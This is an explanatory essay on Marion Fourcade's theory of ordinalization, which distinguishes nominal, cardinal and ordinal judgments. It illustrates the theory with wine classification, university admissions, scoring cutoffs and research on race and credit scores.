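# Marion Fourcade's "Ordinalization" (2016): a theory of how societies come to rank people and things

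## The essay, the award, and three ways of classifying

Marion Fourcade published "Ordinalization", an essay on how people and institutions classify things, in the journal *Sociological Theory* in September 2016. She distinguishes nominal judgments about what a thing is, cardinal judgments about how much of it there is, and ordinal judgments about whether it stands above or below something else. Ordinalization is her own term for the process by which societies produce ordinal judgments and spread them through social institutions and technical tools. Credit scores and university league tables are products of this process.

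Fourcade is a French sociologist who received her doctorate from Harvard in 2000 and teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. She first became known for her studies of economists, particularly of how their profession took different forms in the United States, Britain and France. Before 2016 she had also written about the classification of French wine and, with the sociologist Kieran Healy, about American consumer credit, which suggests the range she wanted one theory to cover. In *Political Economy of the Ordinal Society*, a talk at Stanford University, Fourcade (2025) described scores and metrics as a largely unseen framework on which social life now rests.

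The essay grew out of a lecture that came with the Lewis A. Coser Award for Theoretical Agenda-Setting, which the Theory Section of the American Sociological Association established in 2006. Coser was a German-born American sociologist best known for a book on the functions of social conflict. In its 2026 meeting program, the association describes the award's recipient as a mid-career sociologist whose work promises to set the agenda of the field.

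Fourcade received the Coser Award in 2014, two years before the essay appeared, so the essay cannot be what the section was honoring. The two are easy to confuse because the journal put the award's name and year in the essay's subtitle. The American Sociological Association's page *The Theory Section's Edward Shils-James Coleman Prize for Best Graduate Student Paper*, which lists the winners of all the section's prizes, names no book or article for any Coser winner, though it does name one for the separate Theory Prize of 2014, Christian Borch's *The Politics of Crowds*. According to Harvard University's *Ellis Monk awarded ASA Theory Section Award* (2026), the Coser Award has since gone to Monk, whose research on skin tone Fourcade cited in the essay.

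### Nominal, cardinal and ordinal judgments

A nominal judgment settles what kind of thing or person something is. Fourcade's example is the taxonomy of Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist whose *Systema Naturae* (1735) sorted the living world into classes, orders and genera. The taxonomy assigns each plant to a species without ranking a buttercup above or below a rose. Barnard and Fourcade (2021), in *Das Unbehagen an der Ordinalisierung* ("Ordinality and its Discontents"), restate the scheme with new examples, including the French idea of *terroir*, the combination of soil, climate and history that gives a local wine its character. The villages of Vosne-Romanée and Morey-St-Denis are a few kilometers apart and both make their reds from Pinot Noir, but a grower in Vosne-Romanée will still insist that the two villages' wines can't be compared.

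People have to create such boundaries, which they do through what the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel calls "lumping" (playing down the differences within a group) and "splitting" (playing up the differences between groups). Barnard and Fourcade give the example of race, where people divided gradual variation in physical appearance into sharply separate kinds and lost sight of the enormous variation within each.

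A cardinal judgment is about how many or how much, and the size of a difference matters. The essay's example is the number of marriages in the United States each year. To count them, a statistician has to treat every marriage as an equal unit, whether it is a first wedding at twenty or a fourth at seventy. Elections work the same way. A passionate vote counts as much as an indifferent one, and a difference of one vote can decide the result.

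An ordinal judgment ranks a thing or person higher or lower than others by a stable criterion. Fourcade's example is a list of countries ranked by corruption. Whoever makes the list must first decide what corruption is and that more of it is worse. This is a judgment about quality, as in nominal classification. They must also apply the same measure to every country, as in counting. Unlike a count, the list ranks countries as better or worse, not just as having less or more corruption.

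An ordinal judgment discards information about the size of differences. If three students get exam marks of 91, 90 and 60, and the teacher ranks them 1, 2 and 3, the gaps of one mark and thirty marks each become a gap of one place. The marks can't be recovered from the ranks, since 91, 61 and 60 would have produced the same list. Ranks also depend on who else took the exam. If a fourth student gets 90.5, the student with 90 drops to third, even though their mark hasn't changed. And if the teacher records only who passed, with a pass mark of 50, the order is lost as well and all the students belong to a single kind.

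### Why rankings rest on numbers

People can rank without numbers. Barnard and Fourcade note that French experts long assessed intelligence by "ability", "virtue" or "talent", which they thought relevant but did not clearly define. An examiner using such criteria can correctly place one pupil above another but will struggle to explain why. The method is also of little use for comparing very large numbers of strangers. In the United States, intelligence tests replaced expert opinion fairly early because giving everyone the same questions and a number seemed more neutral and more democratic. The tests also made it easy to compare whole populations, and people used those comparisons to defend the existing ethnic hierarchy.

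Someone has to produce the numbers first, and the attempt can fail. For its census of 1800, the French state asked each *département* for quantitative information about its population. The *départements* sent back detailed written descriptions instead. Officials in Paris could not combine these into a picture of France or use them to tell which *département* was richer or needier than another.

The missing step was commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on one common scale so that people can compare them. It usually takes several decisions: which qualities to include, how to measure each one, and how much weight each should carry in the total. Take two hospitals, scored out of 100 for survival and for comfort. Hospital A gets 90 and 50, hospital B gets 70 and 80. If survival carries 70 percent of the weight, the totals are

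A: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78
B: 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 = 73

and A comes first. With equal weights A gets 70 and B gets 75, and the order flips. Nothing about either hospital has changed. The weights express somebody's view of what matters in a hospital, and a reader who sees only 78 and 73 may take the ranking for a plain fact about the two buildings and their staff.

Most modern rankings are therefore based on cardinal measurements. An American credit score, for example, is a number, commonly between 300 and 850, calculated from a person's record of borrowing. It preserves the size of the gaps between people as well as their order. When lenders use the score to rank applicants, they make an ordinal judgment in Fourcade's sense. The same number can be used for cardinal or ordinal judgments, so telling which kind is being made requires looking at how people use it.

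### Stevens, Blau and Dumont

Two of Fourcade's three names are familiar from statistics courses. They go back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose 1946 article "On the Theory of Scales of Measurement" sorted scales by what a researcher can do to the numbers without losing their meaning.

| Stevens's scale | Change that leaves the meaning intact | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | Any one-to-one exchange of labels | Numbers on football shirts |
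| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

Fourcade's cardinal judgment covers roughly what Stevens divided between interval and ratio scales. He put counting among the ratio scales.

Stevens concluded from his rule that, strictly speaking, researchers should not take means of ordinal data. Suppose critics rate restaurants low, middle or high. One restaurant gets a low and a high, and another gets two middles. If an editor codes the levels as 1, 2 and 4, the first restaurant averages 2.5 and the second averages 2. If the editor codes them as 1, 3 and 4, the first still averages 2.5, but the second averages 3. Both codings respect the order, so the editor cannot tell from the order alone which restaurant is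 better on average.

Stevens asked which arithmetic is legitimate. Fourcade asks what people do when they classify, which includes averaging star ratings, as websites routinely do, whether or not that arithmetic is legitimate. Stevens's scales are also cumulative, so a ratio scale carries all the information of the simpler ones and more. Fourcade's three judgments don't build on one another in this way. An official who counts heads for the army is doing something different from what Linnaeus did, for a different purpose, rather than improving on it.

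The sociologist Peter Blau brought a similar distinction into the study of social structure in the 1970s. He called any attribute that affects who associates with whom a "parameter". Nominal parameters, such as religion or sex, divide people into groups with no built-in order. Graduated parameters, such as income or education, spread people along a scale. Each produces its own sort of difference, heterogeneity in the nominal case and inequality in the graduated one, and the two need different mathematics. Blau measured heterogeneity as the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups:

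1 − Σpᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of the population in group i. Two equal groups give 0.5 and ten equal groups give 0.9. The formula takes no notice of which group is on top. A measure of inequality has to start from the distances between people, such as the gaps between their incomes.

Blau also asked what happens when parameters line up, so that knowing someone's race tells you a good deal about their income, and what happens when they cut across each other. Fourcade has a similar interest in how kind and rank combine. But she separates quantity from rank, which Blau's graduated parameters hold together. She also treats classification as something that people and organizations do with particular tools, and might do differently, whereas Blau treats the parameters as attributes of a population.

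The French anthropologist Louis Dumont distinguished stratification from hierarchy. In *Homo Hierarchicus* (1966), a study of caste in India, he objected to colleagues who described caste as an extreme form of social stratification. He took stratification to mean that people are basically the same sort of being and have more or less of some common thing. In a hierarchy, people belong to unequal kinds, and their kind determines their rank. Dumont pointed to the king, who had wealth and force but ranked below the priest because rank depended on purity. Later scholars of India have objected that this is largely the Brahmins' own picture of their society, but the distinction can hold even if that picture is wrong. In Fourcade's terms, a hierarchy combines nominal and ordinal judgment, so that naming someone's kind also ranks them. Stratification allows a person to move along the scale while remaining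 the same kind of person.

### Three types that overlap

Fourcade's three judgments are ideal types, Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified pictures that researchers compare with real cases, which never quite fit them. Even her plainest examples mix the types. Counting marriages is a cardinal judgment, but it first requires a nominal judgment about what a marriage is. Until 2015, some American states left same-sex couples out of the count because state law did not recognize them as married.

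*Terroir* mixes them too. Every *terroir* is in principle unique, but the French system of wine classification places vineyards on levels, growers fight over who belongs on which, and huge differences in price follow. Barnard and Fourcade admit that a wine lover could fairly object to their example, and they call the urge to rank groups a human universal. That is a strong claim to base on a few cases, though it would explain why purely nominal schemes are so hard to find. Monk's research on skin tone gives a better-documented example of mixing. American institutions officially recognize a few separate races, but disadvantage also increases by degrees as skin gets darker, so a graded scale operates alongside the categories.

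The category "Hispanic" is the richest of these cases. For a long time American officials and companies treated migrants from different parts of Latin America as distinct groups. The sociologist Cristina Mora has shown that activists began to gather them under one heading in the 1970s, because legislators and businesses would find it harder to overlook one large group than several small ones. The activists enlarged a nominal category to gain a cardinal advantage. To be counted, people had to answer the census and choose the label, and community organizations ran laborious campaigns to persuade them. Barnard and Fourcade read the attempt to add a citizenship question to the census as an effort by opponents to make the group look smaller on paper.

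As the Hispanic total rose, African Americans lost their position as the country's largest minority. Some pointed in response to the greater oppression they had suffered, which is an ordinal argument, or to their much longer history in the country, which Barnard and Fourcade class as a nominal one. The dispute was over which sort of judgment should count. The three types are most useful for identifying such disputes, which are easy to miss when people are arguing over the right label for a group.

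Counting can also give a category new force. Biologists and officials in mid-century California collected and identified many kinds of fish, including the small delta smelt. Decades later, its falling numbers made it an endangered species. Environmental groups could then defend it against the state's water industry as unique and irreplaceable, terms people had not used for it when it was plentiful.

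In "Ordinalization" (2016), Fourcade claims that liberal democracies, by trying to keep judgments of kind apart from judgments of rank, have strengthened both. A new census category is therefore consistent with the theory, which predicts growth in categories as well as in rankings. But this also makes the claim harder to refute, because more categories and more rankings would each seem to confirm it. Readers often summarize the paper differently, as the story of a move from nominal to ordinal in which scales gradually replace categories. The title encourages this reading, and so to some extent does the 2021 article, in which Barnard and Fourcade find a general logic of ordinalization in present-day societies and treat the survival of racial categories mainly as a form of resistance to it.

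## How liberal democracies strengthen both categories and rankings

Until 1789 the French Estates General was divided into clergy, nobles and commoners, and a man's estate determined both his social category and his rank. The Revolution replaced it with a National Assembly of citizens. Barnard and Fourcade tell this story to explain the rise of vote-counting, but it also illustrates the starting point of the argument in "Ordinalization", which is that estates, castes and races all ranked people by kind.

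Liberals want differences of kind, such as being Catholic or Protestant, to carry no rank, but they accept that some individuals will rank above others as long as everyone faces the same test. Barnard and Fourcade call this separation of kind from rank the political dream of liberal democracies.

Abolishing a hierarchy in law leaves many of its effects in place. Liberal democracies try to repair those effects, which requires recognizing the categories behind them, because a government can't help a group without saying who belongs to it. They also try to treat people equally, which requires ignoring the same categories. Recognition brings census questions, antidiscrimination offices and advocacy groups, while equal treatment brings examinations, scores and firms that sell them. These organizations each have their own staff and supporters, and the work of one doesn't remove the demand for another.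 Fourcade argues that categories and rankings therefore grow together.

Admissions officers at the University of Michigan tried to meet both demands with one scale. They had judged black and white applicants separately before moving everyone to a single points table that gave minority applicants a bonus. By the late 1990s the bonus was 20 points, while a perfect score on the SAT, a national admissions test, earned 12. Barnard and Fourcade call this the system's Achilles heel, because putting race and test results on one scale let opponents see exactly what race was "worth". In 2003 the Supreme Court rejected the points but let universities consider race as part of a qualitative judgment of each applicant. Admissions officers could still weigh past disadvantage and minority numbers, but only under the vague heading of "diversity". In 2023 the Court withdrew most of that permission. Michigan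 clearly illustrates the conflict Fourcade describes, but it is a poor example of categories and rankings both growing stronger, since official recognition of race weakened there.

### Why categories multiply

Antidiscrimination laws create a need for categories, since it is hard to show that a bank or a school discriminates without counting whom it turns away. In 1977 the US government gave its agencies a standard list of races and ethnic groups, largely so that they could enforce civil rights law. Groups left off the list had no official figures to show that they were disadvantaged. Arab American organizations spent decades asking for their own category because official statistics counted Arab Americans as white. The government added "Middle Eastern or North African" in 2024.

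American officials recognize some categories that people do not choose, above all race, but treat religion as a private matter. Barnard and Fourcade take this distinction from the sociologist Paul Starr and add that states have recognized groups to control them as well as to protect them.

Groups at the bottom often defend the category that marks them out, since movements find it hard to organize people who each regard their own position as unique. Latin American governments long promoted *mestizaje*, the idea that racial mixing would gradually move the whole population up a scale of whiteness, and used it to oppose people who organized as black or indigenous. African Americans have similar reasons to be wary of mixed identities, and Barnard and Fourcade report that they seldom describe themselves as mixed race, even when DNA tests show varied ancestry. Groups at the top have an interest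 in categories too. Simone de Beauvoir argued that men define themselves by setting women apart as an Other whom they can rule.

Categories also grow through what the philosopher Ian Hacking called looping. People change in response to the categories that others apply to them, and the change then strengthens or alters the categories. For example, some people believe that there are exactly two genders and that some people are born with a body that doesn't match theirs. According to Barnard and Fourcade, many transsexual people adopt this view, at least publicly, partly because it helps get insurers to pay for gender transition. The insurers then see patients who fit the two-gender view and have little reason to revise it. Discontent with only two categories can also lead to more of them. When Barnard and Fourcade were writing, Facebook offered 71 gender options and the list was still growing.

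### Why rankings multiply

Fourcade traces the appeal of rankings to de-categorization, leveling and freedom. De-categorization replaces membership in a category with a position on a scale. In 1948 the biologist Alfred Kinsey rated the sexual histories of American men from 0, exclusively heterosexual, to 6, exclusively homosexual. "The world is not to be divided into sheep and goats," he wrote. But a 5 on Kinsey's scale is no better or worse than a 2, so the scale is an odd example of ordinal judgment as Fourcade defines it.

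Barnard and Fourcade insist that such scales always express a ranking, citing a 2014 dispute at Wellesley, a women's college in Massachusetts. Students argued over whether a classmate who identified as "masculine-of-center genderqueer" could hold the student government post responsible for diversity. Critics thought the job should not go to someone who presented as a man, because men are less disadvantaged than women. But these critics were ranking two familiar categories, men and women, rather than grading the student by position on a continuum.

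Disability fits the theory better, since a child's place on the scale could determine where the child lived. In the 1950s, children whom experts classed as mentally disabled usually went to an institution. Parents used intelligence scales to argue that some children belonged in a middle category, learning difficulties, and should go to ordinary schools with extra help. The autism spectrum has served a similar purpose more recently. Barnard and Fourcade note that France and Germany have been slower to give up the view that such children belong in special institutions.

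Leveling puts everyone on the same scale. In *The unbearable rightness of being ranked*, Fourcade (2021) gives the example of Canada's points system for immigrants, which was part of an official effort to end racial discrimination. Earlier rules had favored Europeans, but from 1967 immigration officers awarded points for such things as education, language and age. The same degree earns the same points for anyone, though not everyone has had the same chance to get one. An official can defend a refusal by citing the applicant's score, without mentioning where the applicant comes from, which makes the scale attractive to a government that has promised not to discriminate.

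Rankings also appear to give people freedom, because in principle anyone can raise a score by working harder, whereas nobody can leave a caste that way. If people believe this, they start to see a low position as the person's own doing and self-improvement as a duty. Barnard and Fourcade find this pattern in medicine. In 1965 the psychiatrist Karl Menninger wrote that most people have some degree of mental illness at some time. If mental health is a matter of degree, even people who are well can try to improve it. Barnard and Fourcade see the use of antidepressants for self-improvement, and of stimulants such as Ritalin under pressure at school, as signs of an economy in which people are expected to keep improving themselves.

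People and organizations also change their behavior because somebody is measuring or ranking them, which sociologists call reactivity. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder documented it in American law schools, which *U.S. News* ranks every year. Schools moved scholarship money toward applicants with high test scores, and some gave their own unemployed graduates short-term jobs to raise the published employment rate. When competitors do this, a school that changes nothing falls in the ranking, so even deans who think the ranking is worthless have to work on it.

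### Place names and point scores in wine

Wine is Fourcade's clearest example of a category and a ranking competing over the same object. A bottle can carry the name Saint-Émilion only if the grapes grew within a legal boundary around that town near Bordeaux. A Californian can't earn the name by making better wine, but any producer can earn a score of 95 from the American critic Robert Parker.

Parker started his newsletter, *The Wine Advocate*, in 1978 and scored wines out of 100. According to *The Wrath of Grapes* (Schoenfeld, 2015), he believed that many respected producers were passing off thin wines as fashionable. His highest scores turned unknown estates into cult favorites, which is the freedom that rankings are supposed to offer. Customers came into shops with a name and a number and, according to the Napa winemaker Michael Mondavi, "not one word about the style or character of the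 wine".

Producers responded to critics' scores. A New York wine director told Schoenfeld that, for a time, many Spanish wines were made in a certain way to get a score. Fourcade describes winemakers who pay for advice on how to reach 100. Enologix, a California company, sells chemical analyses meant to predict what critics will think of a wine. Even people who disagreed with the scores had to take account of them. The Napa grower Steve Matthiasson thought a 1998 Mondavi cabernet was the best wine he owned, but because critics had dismissed it, he and his wife took bottles they liked less to friends' dinners.

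Some producers fought back by appealing to place. In 2011 Rajat Parr and Jasmine Hirsch founded In Pursuit of Balance, a group of California pinot noir makers who wanted less alcohol and more restraint. Parr wants drinkers to taste the shale and the cold Pacific wind of his vineyard, and he rejects the idea that blending the best grapes from different areas makes the best wine. This is a nominal objection to an ordinal system, but it is weaker than it sounds because place alone does not determine what a wine is like. Schoenfeld opens with two neighboring vineyards that share the same soil and sunlight but produce completely different wines, largely because Parr picks much earlier than his neighbor.

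Saint-Émilion has also ranked its estates since 1955. It revises the list roughly every ten years, and estates have gone to court over their grades.

Rankings have recently spread further into the world of *terroir* wine. The Michelin Guide (2025) announced that it would award wine estates around the world one, two or three "grapes" on the basis of "five universal criteria". It began with Burgundy, where the Michelin Guide's *The Winners of the First MICHELIN Grape Selection* (2026) lists 94 estates, and Michelin (2026) followed with 83 in Bordeaux. In each region, 62 estates received grapes, and nine of those received three. The matching numbers may be a coincidence, or the inspectors may have judged estates mainly against others in the same region. In that case, the same number of grapes would not necessarily indicate the same quality in both regions, even though the criteria are universal.

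Place names have multiplied as well. The US government approved its first official wine region in 1980, two years after Parker started his newsletter, and there are now more than 270. So both categories and rankings have grown in American wine. But growers wanted these regions so they could use a name that competitors elsewhere could not. Nobody created them to repair an injustice, so the cause can't be the one Fourcade gives for liberal democracies. If ordinary commerce can make both categories and rankings grow, their growth is weak evidence that liberalism caused it.

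### Is there a general trend?

"Ordinalization" relies throughout on examples like these, which Fourcade chose to illustrate the argument. She does not count rankings over time or estimate what share of decisions about jobs, loans or school places depends on them. In her 2021 reply, Fourcade says that how much scores matter to the people who receive them is "an empirical question", and that the reach of ranking systems is "still very far from complete". She adds that people's reactions range from panic about surveillance to complete indifference.

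Barnard and Fourcade concede that the trend is uneven and discuss what holds it back in the last part of their article. Race is their main example. The American press celebrated Caitlyn Jenner for coming out as transgender and condemned Rachel Dolezal, a white woman who identified as black. The racial boundary had not become fluid as the gender boundary had, although the census has let people choose more than one race since 2000.

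Fourcade's best evidence of change over time comes from politics. She argues that Americans now line up on a single scale from left to right, so that a person's party predicts their view on almost any issue. She cites a study by Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman of surveys from 1972 to 2004. But Baldassarri and Gelman found that the correlation between people's views on different issues rose by only about two percentage points per decade, while the correlation between views and party rose more than twice as fast. They concluded that the parties had become better at sorting voters, and that voters had not become much more consistent. This looks more like two party categories becoming more distinct than like the spread of a single left-right scale.

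Psychiatry also fits the argument less well than Barnard and Fourcade acknowledge. They treat the American Psychiatric Association's 1980 diagnostic manual as a step toward a continuum, because its checklists included symptoms that almost anyone might have. But they also report that reformers began campaigning in the late 1990s to replace the manual's separate disease categories with scales of severity, and failed to persuade clinicians that the scales would be reliable and useful. The 1980 manual is best known for drawing sharp lines between disorders, so the market for antidepressants may have boomed under a system of separate categories.

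Teachers in Houston went to court over their school district's use of statistical estimates of how much each teacher had improved pupils' results. The district used these estimates to award bonuses and to penalize supposedly weak teachers. The teachers' union challenged the system's accuracy, fairness and transparency, and the judge agreed that secret algorithms were incompatible with the rule of law. Because this objection was to secrecy, publishing the formula might have satisfied it, and the district remained free to rank teachers in other ways.

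The most ambitious addition in the 2021 article is the "cardinal revolt". Liberal democracies often combine majority rule with protection for minority groups, but populists claim to speak for "the people" against an elite and treat a bare majority as the only source of legitimacy. Barnard and Fourcade link this to ordinalization by arguing that finer distinctions between individuals threaten people whose power depends on the size of their group. Their examples include Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela, where they say governments intimidated voters but still counted votes equally. Venezuela no longer fits, since its electoral authority declared Nicolás Maduro the winner in 2024 without publishing detailed results. The link to ordinalization is also weak, because the movements they describe mostly attack protections for minorities, which depend on categories, and the article offers little evidence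 that these movements' supporters object to scores or rankings.

National differences provide a better test. The French state has embraced equal treatment and officially recognizes only citizens, not racial groups. It selects among citizens by competitive examinations, the *concours*, so only the rankings half of Fourcade's prediction clearly holds there. Since 1981 France has given extra resources to schools in poor districts, and a defender of the theory could call those districts categories. But if any target of public spending counts as a category, it is very hard to find a country where categories are not growing.

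Brazil is stronger evidence for Fourcade's argument. Barnard and Fourcade describe it as a country that grades people by color instead of dividing them into a few separate races. In 2012 it passed a law that reserves places at federal universities for black, brown and indigenous students, among others. Many universities have since set up panels that look at applicants and decide whether they qualify. To remedy inequality along a color scale, Brazilian officials had to divide people on that scale into those who qualified and those who did not.

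## How rankings produce new categories and hide old ones

Brazil's admissions panels divided a color scale into two groups because a law required it. In "Ordinalization", Fourcade argues that people also turn scales back into categories without meaning to, by using scales with only a few steps and by setting cutoffs on finer ones. A ranking can also turn differences between groups into differences in individual merit, so an old category keeps shaping people's lives under another name. Her main evidence for this is an unpublished study of credit scores, and later research contradicts part of it.

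### Steps and cutoffs

Michelin's inspectors give a restaurant one, two or three stars, or none. The scale is ordinal, but it has so few steps that each one also names a category. Diners and chefs talk about three-star restaurants as a type, with its own prices and style of service.

In 1855, wine brokers sorted the leading estates of the Médoc, north of Bordeaux, into five classes, mostly by the prices their wines fetched. Prices have changed a great deal since then, but only Mouton Rothschild has moved up a class, becoming a first growth in 1973. "Second growth" is now close to a nominal category. A buyer acquires the title with the estate and keeps it even after a run of bad vintages.

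A fine scale gets divided into categories when someone has to use it to make a yes-or-no decision. Many American school districts admit children to gifted programs at an IQ of 130, which about 2 percent of children reach. A child's score can easily vary by three points from one sitting to the next, so a tester can't reliably tell a 129 from a 131, but only the child who scores 131 enters the program and is called gifted. Similarly, BB+ and BBB– are neighboring grades on a bond rating scale of about twenty, but the first is "junk" and the second is "investment grade." Some funds aren't allowed to hold junk bonds, so a downgrade from BBB– to BB+ can force them to sell, while a downgrade from A to A– would not.

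Fourcade's mortgage example, a credit score of 620, is out of date. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, used to require at least that score for loans submitted through its automated system, Desktop Underwriter. It dropped the minimum for loan files created on or after November 16, 2025, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). Its counterpart Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025).

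Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains that the company still applies a cutoff, but now takes it from its own risk model, which also considers savings, debts and the property. The software had used the credit score only to decide whose risk to assess, and the company expects the change to have a negligible effect on approvals. However, someone with a score of 610, who used to know which side of the cutoff they were on, now has to ask a lender to run the software to find out.

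The old line affected how lenders behaved. The economist Benjamin Keys and colleagues compared subprime borrowers just above and just below 620 who had supplied little proof of income. Those just above should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted roughly 10 to 25 percent more often. The researchers attribute this to lenders checking borrowers above 620 less carefully because their loans were easier to sell to investors. Other economists think the lenders were following an older rule of thumb about whom to check. On either account, lenders treated borrowers a point or two apart differently because they fell on different sides of the line.

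Not every cutoff creates a social category, though. The label "gifted" has its own parents' associations and specialist teachers, and some adults still describe themselves that way, but people don't build an identity around scoring below 620. Fourcade's examples don't distinguish between these cases, and her theory would be more precise if it specified what turns an administrative cutoff into a social category. A public name and consequences that last for years probably contribute.

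### From a score to a type of customer

In *Classification Situations*, an article first published in 2013, Fourcade and Healy (2017) give their fullest account of how this happens in credit. Max Weber used "class situation" for the life chances that people share because of what they own or can sell in a market. Fourcade and Healy propose that a person's place in a scoring system, which they call a classification situation, can affect life chances in the same way.

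They distinguish boundary classifications, which determine who gets into a market, from within-market classifications, which determine on what terms. A bank officer in the 1950s turned a risky applicant away. A lender using credit scores can accept the same applicant and charge more. Between 1989 and 2007, the share of the poorest fifth of American households with a bank account rose from 56 to 75 percent. Payday lenders, who offer small advances on wages at annualized rates that typically exceed 400 percent, grew from about 2,000 shops in 1996 to 23,600 in 2007. Their customers need a bank account, so wider access to banking also gave these lenders more potential borrowers. "Subprime", which had described a range of risk, came to mean a type of customer that firms sought out.

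Fourcade and Healy say these positions can have class-like effects, but their own material shows how much the older categories still matter within the new ones. In focus groups that the Center for Responsible Lending held in 2010, Black payday borrowers were more likely to describe the loans as a necessary service, available when banks weren't. White borrowers talked about "loans from hell" and compared them to slavery. Both groups used the same product, but a history of racial exclusion shaped what it meant to them.

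### Race and credit scores

Fourcade reports that once a statistical analysis includes even a crude credit score, race and ethnicity no longer predict adverse credit events, while age and financial literacy still do. The finding comes from an unpublished paper she and Healy presented at a conference in 2013, and the essay doesn't report the sample or the coefficients.

In the abstract of a talk, *Credit Scores and the Moralization of Inequality*, Healy (2015) describes a large survey of American adults in which self-reported credit scores "mostly or wholly eliminate" the power of race, gender, occupation and education to predict people's financial situations. Family structure still mattered, though it was hard to see.

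This reasoning may be circular. If the survey asked about scores and past late payments at the same time, the scores would "predict" the late payments partly because they already reflected them, leaving little for race to explain. In a proper test, researchers would record scores first and then track later defaults. From 2016 to 2019, the National Science Foundation funded Fourcade and Healy to link credit histories with census data, which would make such a test possible.

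The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) compared about 200,000 people's credit reports from 2003 with their reports 18 months later. Black borrowers had fallen behind on payments more often than White borrowers with the same score. In 2022 the company behind VantageScore, a rival to the FICO score, found no such difference, but it had inferred people's race from the racial makeup of their ZIP codes.

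The best evidence now comes from Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, who linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people with a VantageScore of 650, 61 percent of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 52 percent of Hispanic, 47 percent of White and 39 percent of Asian borrowers. They also reproduced the result of the company's ZIP code analysis and showed that guesswork about race was the main reason for it.

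So for Americans in general, race still has predictive value once the score is known. This conflicts with the 2013 finding more sharply than it seems to, because a crude self-reported score should leave more for race to explain than a real one. The 2013 finding may still hold in narrower groups. Bakker and colleagues point out that a later version of a study by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found no such gap among mortgage applicants, who tend to have better credit than the general population.

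Age keeps some predictive value, at least in that the racial gap at a given score is widest among people in their early to mid twenties, whose credit files are short. Financial literacy also correlates with repayment, but Bakker and colleagues found that it could not explain the gaps between groups.

A score can also be right on average for a group but predict poorly for its individual members. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that scores predicted default 7 to 9 percent less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, largely because their files contained less information. This hurts people who would repay but have no way to show it. Blattner and Nelson got little improvement from better statistical models, but Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, got more accurate predictions for young, low-income and minority borrowers from a machine-learning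 model. It is still unclear, then, how much of the problem lies in the data.

### Phantom de-categorization

Fourcade's wider argument could still hold if that finding were wrong. In a hypothetical example, a lender scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, as high or low. In both groups, 5 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers default. But 80 percent of group A score high, compared with 40 percent of group B.

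| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High scorers (defaults) | 800 (40) | 400 (20) |
| Low scorers (defaults) | 200 (40) | 600 (120) |
| Overall default rate | 8% | 14% |
| Rejected if only high scorers get loans | 20% | 60% |
| Rejected among those who would repay | 160 of 920 (17%) | 480 of 860 (56%) |

A statistician who knows only people's groups will find that group B is riskier. Once the statistician also knows their scores, knowing their group doesn't improve the prediction, since a high scorer from B is exactly as safe as a high scorer from A. But a lender who accepts only high scorers still turns away 60 percent of B and 20 percent of A, without asking which group anyone belongs to. Fourcade calls this phantom de-categorization, in which statistical methods seem to remove a category that still structures society.

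Whether the invented score is biased depends on how bias is defined. The score passes one common test of fairness, because the same score means the same risk in both groups. It badly fails another, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a high score in both groups. An earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* reported that real credit scores are too generous to Black borrowers by the first kind of test and too harsh by the second.

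Bakker and colleagues found a large gap in credit scores in 2020, with a median of 604 for Black Americans and 743 for White Americans. The old mortgage cutoff of 620 fell between the two medians.

"Phantom" may be too strong a word for American credit, though. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if lenders could add race to the score, the average gap between Black and White Americans would grow from about 100 points to about 130. Leaving race out therefore affects who gets credit, even though most of the gap remains.

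Fourcade attributes what remains partly to who is visible in the data. Someone who borrows from relatives builds no record with a credit bureau. Fourcade and Healy call people with no score, or one too low to be of use, a "Lumpenscoretariat", after Marx's "lumpenproletariat", the lowest stratum of the poor. This explanation looks weaker now. Bakker and colleagues found that 91 percent of Americans, and 94 percent of Black Americans, have a credit file by age 30. The gaps come mainly from late payments recorded in those files, most commonly on phone, television, electricity and gas bills. Visibility could still matter in a different way, because utility companies often report a customer only after a bill has gone to a debt collector, so a file can show one missed bill but leave out all the bills the customer paid.

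Fourcade also argues that scoring systems record circumstances as choices. A person who misses a payment after losing a job gets the same mark on their file as a person who forgets a bill. Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Categories All the Way Down*, describe how a score can fall even when the borrower does nothing. If a bank lowers a customer's credit limit, the customer's existing balance takes up a larger share of it, and the score falls.

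Bakker and colleagues find that income and wealth account for at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps in late payment, and that similar gaps appear even among people who earn over $300,000 year after year. Where people grew up matters more. White children from families at the 25th percentile of income go on to have average credit scores of 719 if they grew up in Brooklyn and 629 if they grew up in Indianapolis. By comparing children who moved at different ages, the researchers estimate that childhood exposure causes at least half of the differences between hometowns. Children don't choose where they grow up, so this supports Fourcade. But the researchers suspect that children absorb local habits about paying bills. If so, the score does measure conduct, but that conduct was shaped by circumstances in childhood rather than by a recent loss of income.

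Accurate scoring wouldn't end the cycle. People who can't get credit build thinner records, so Blattner and Nelson think unequal access now can lead to unequal scores later. The law review article *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles* argues that wider access to credit could deepen inequality even if every score were correct.

### The precedent of IQ testing

Fourcade uses American intelligence testing as a historical precedent. The French psychologist Alfred Binet published his first test in 1905 to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help. Henry Goddard brought the test to the United States and divided its scale of mental ages into categories of people, coining the word "moron" for adults with a mental age between eight and twelve. Officials treated these labels as types of people. In 1927 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, whom the state had classified as feeble-minded.

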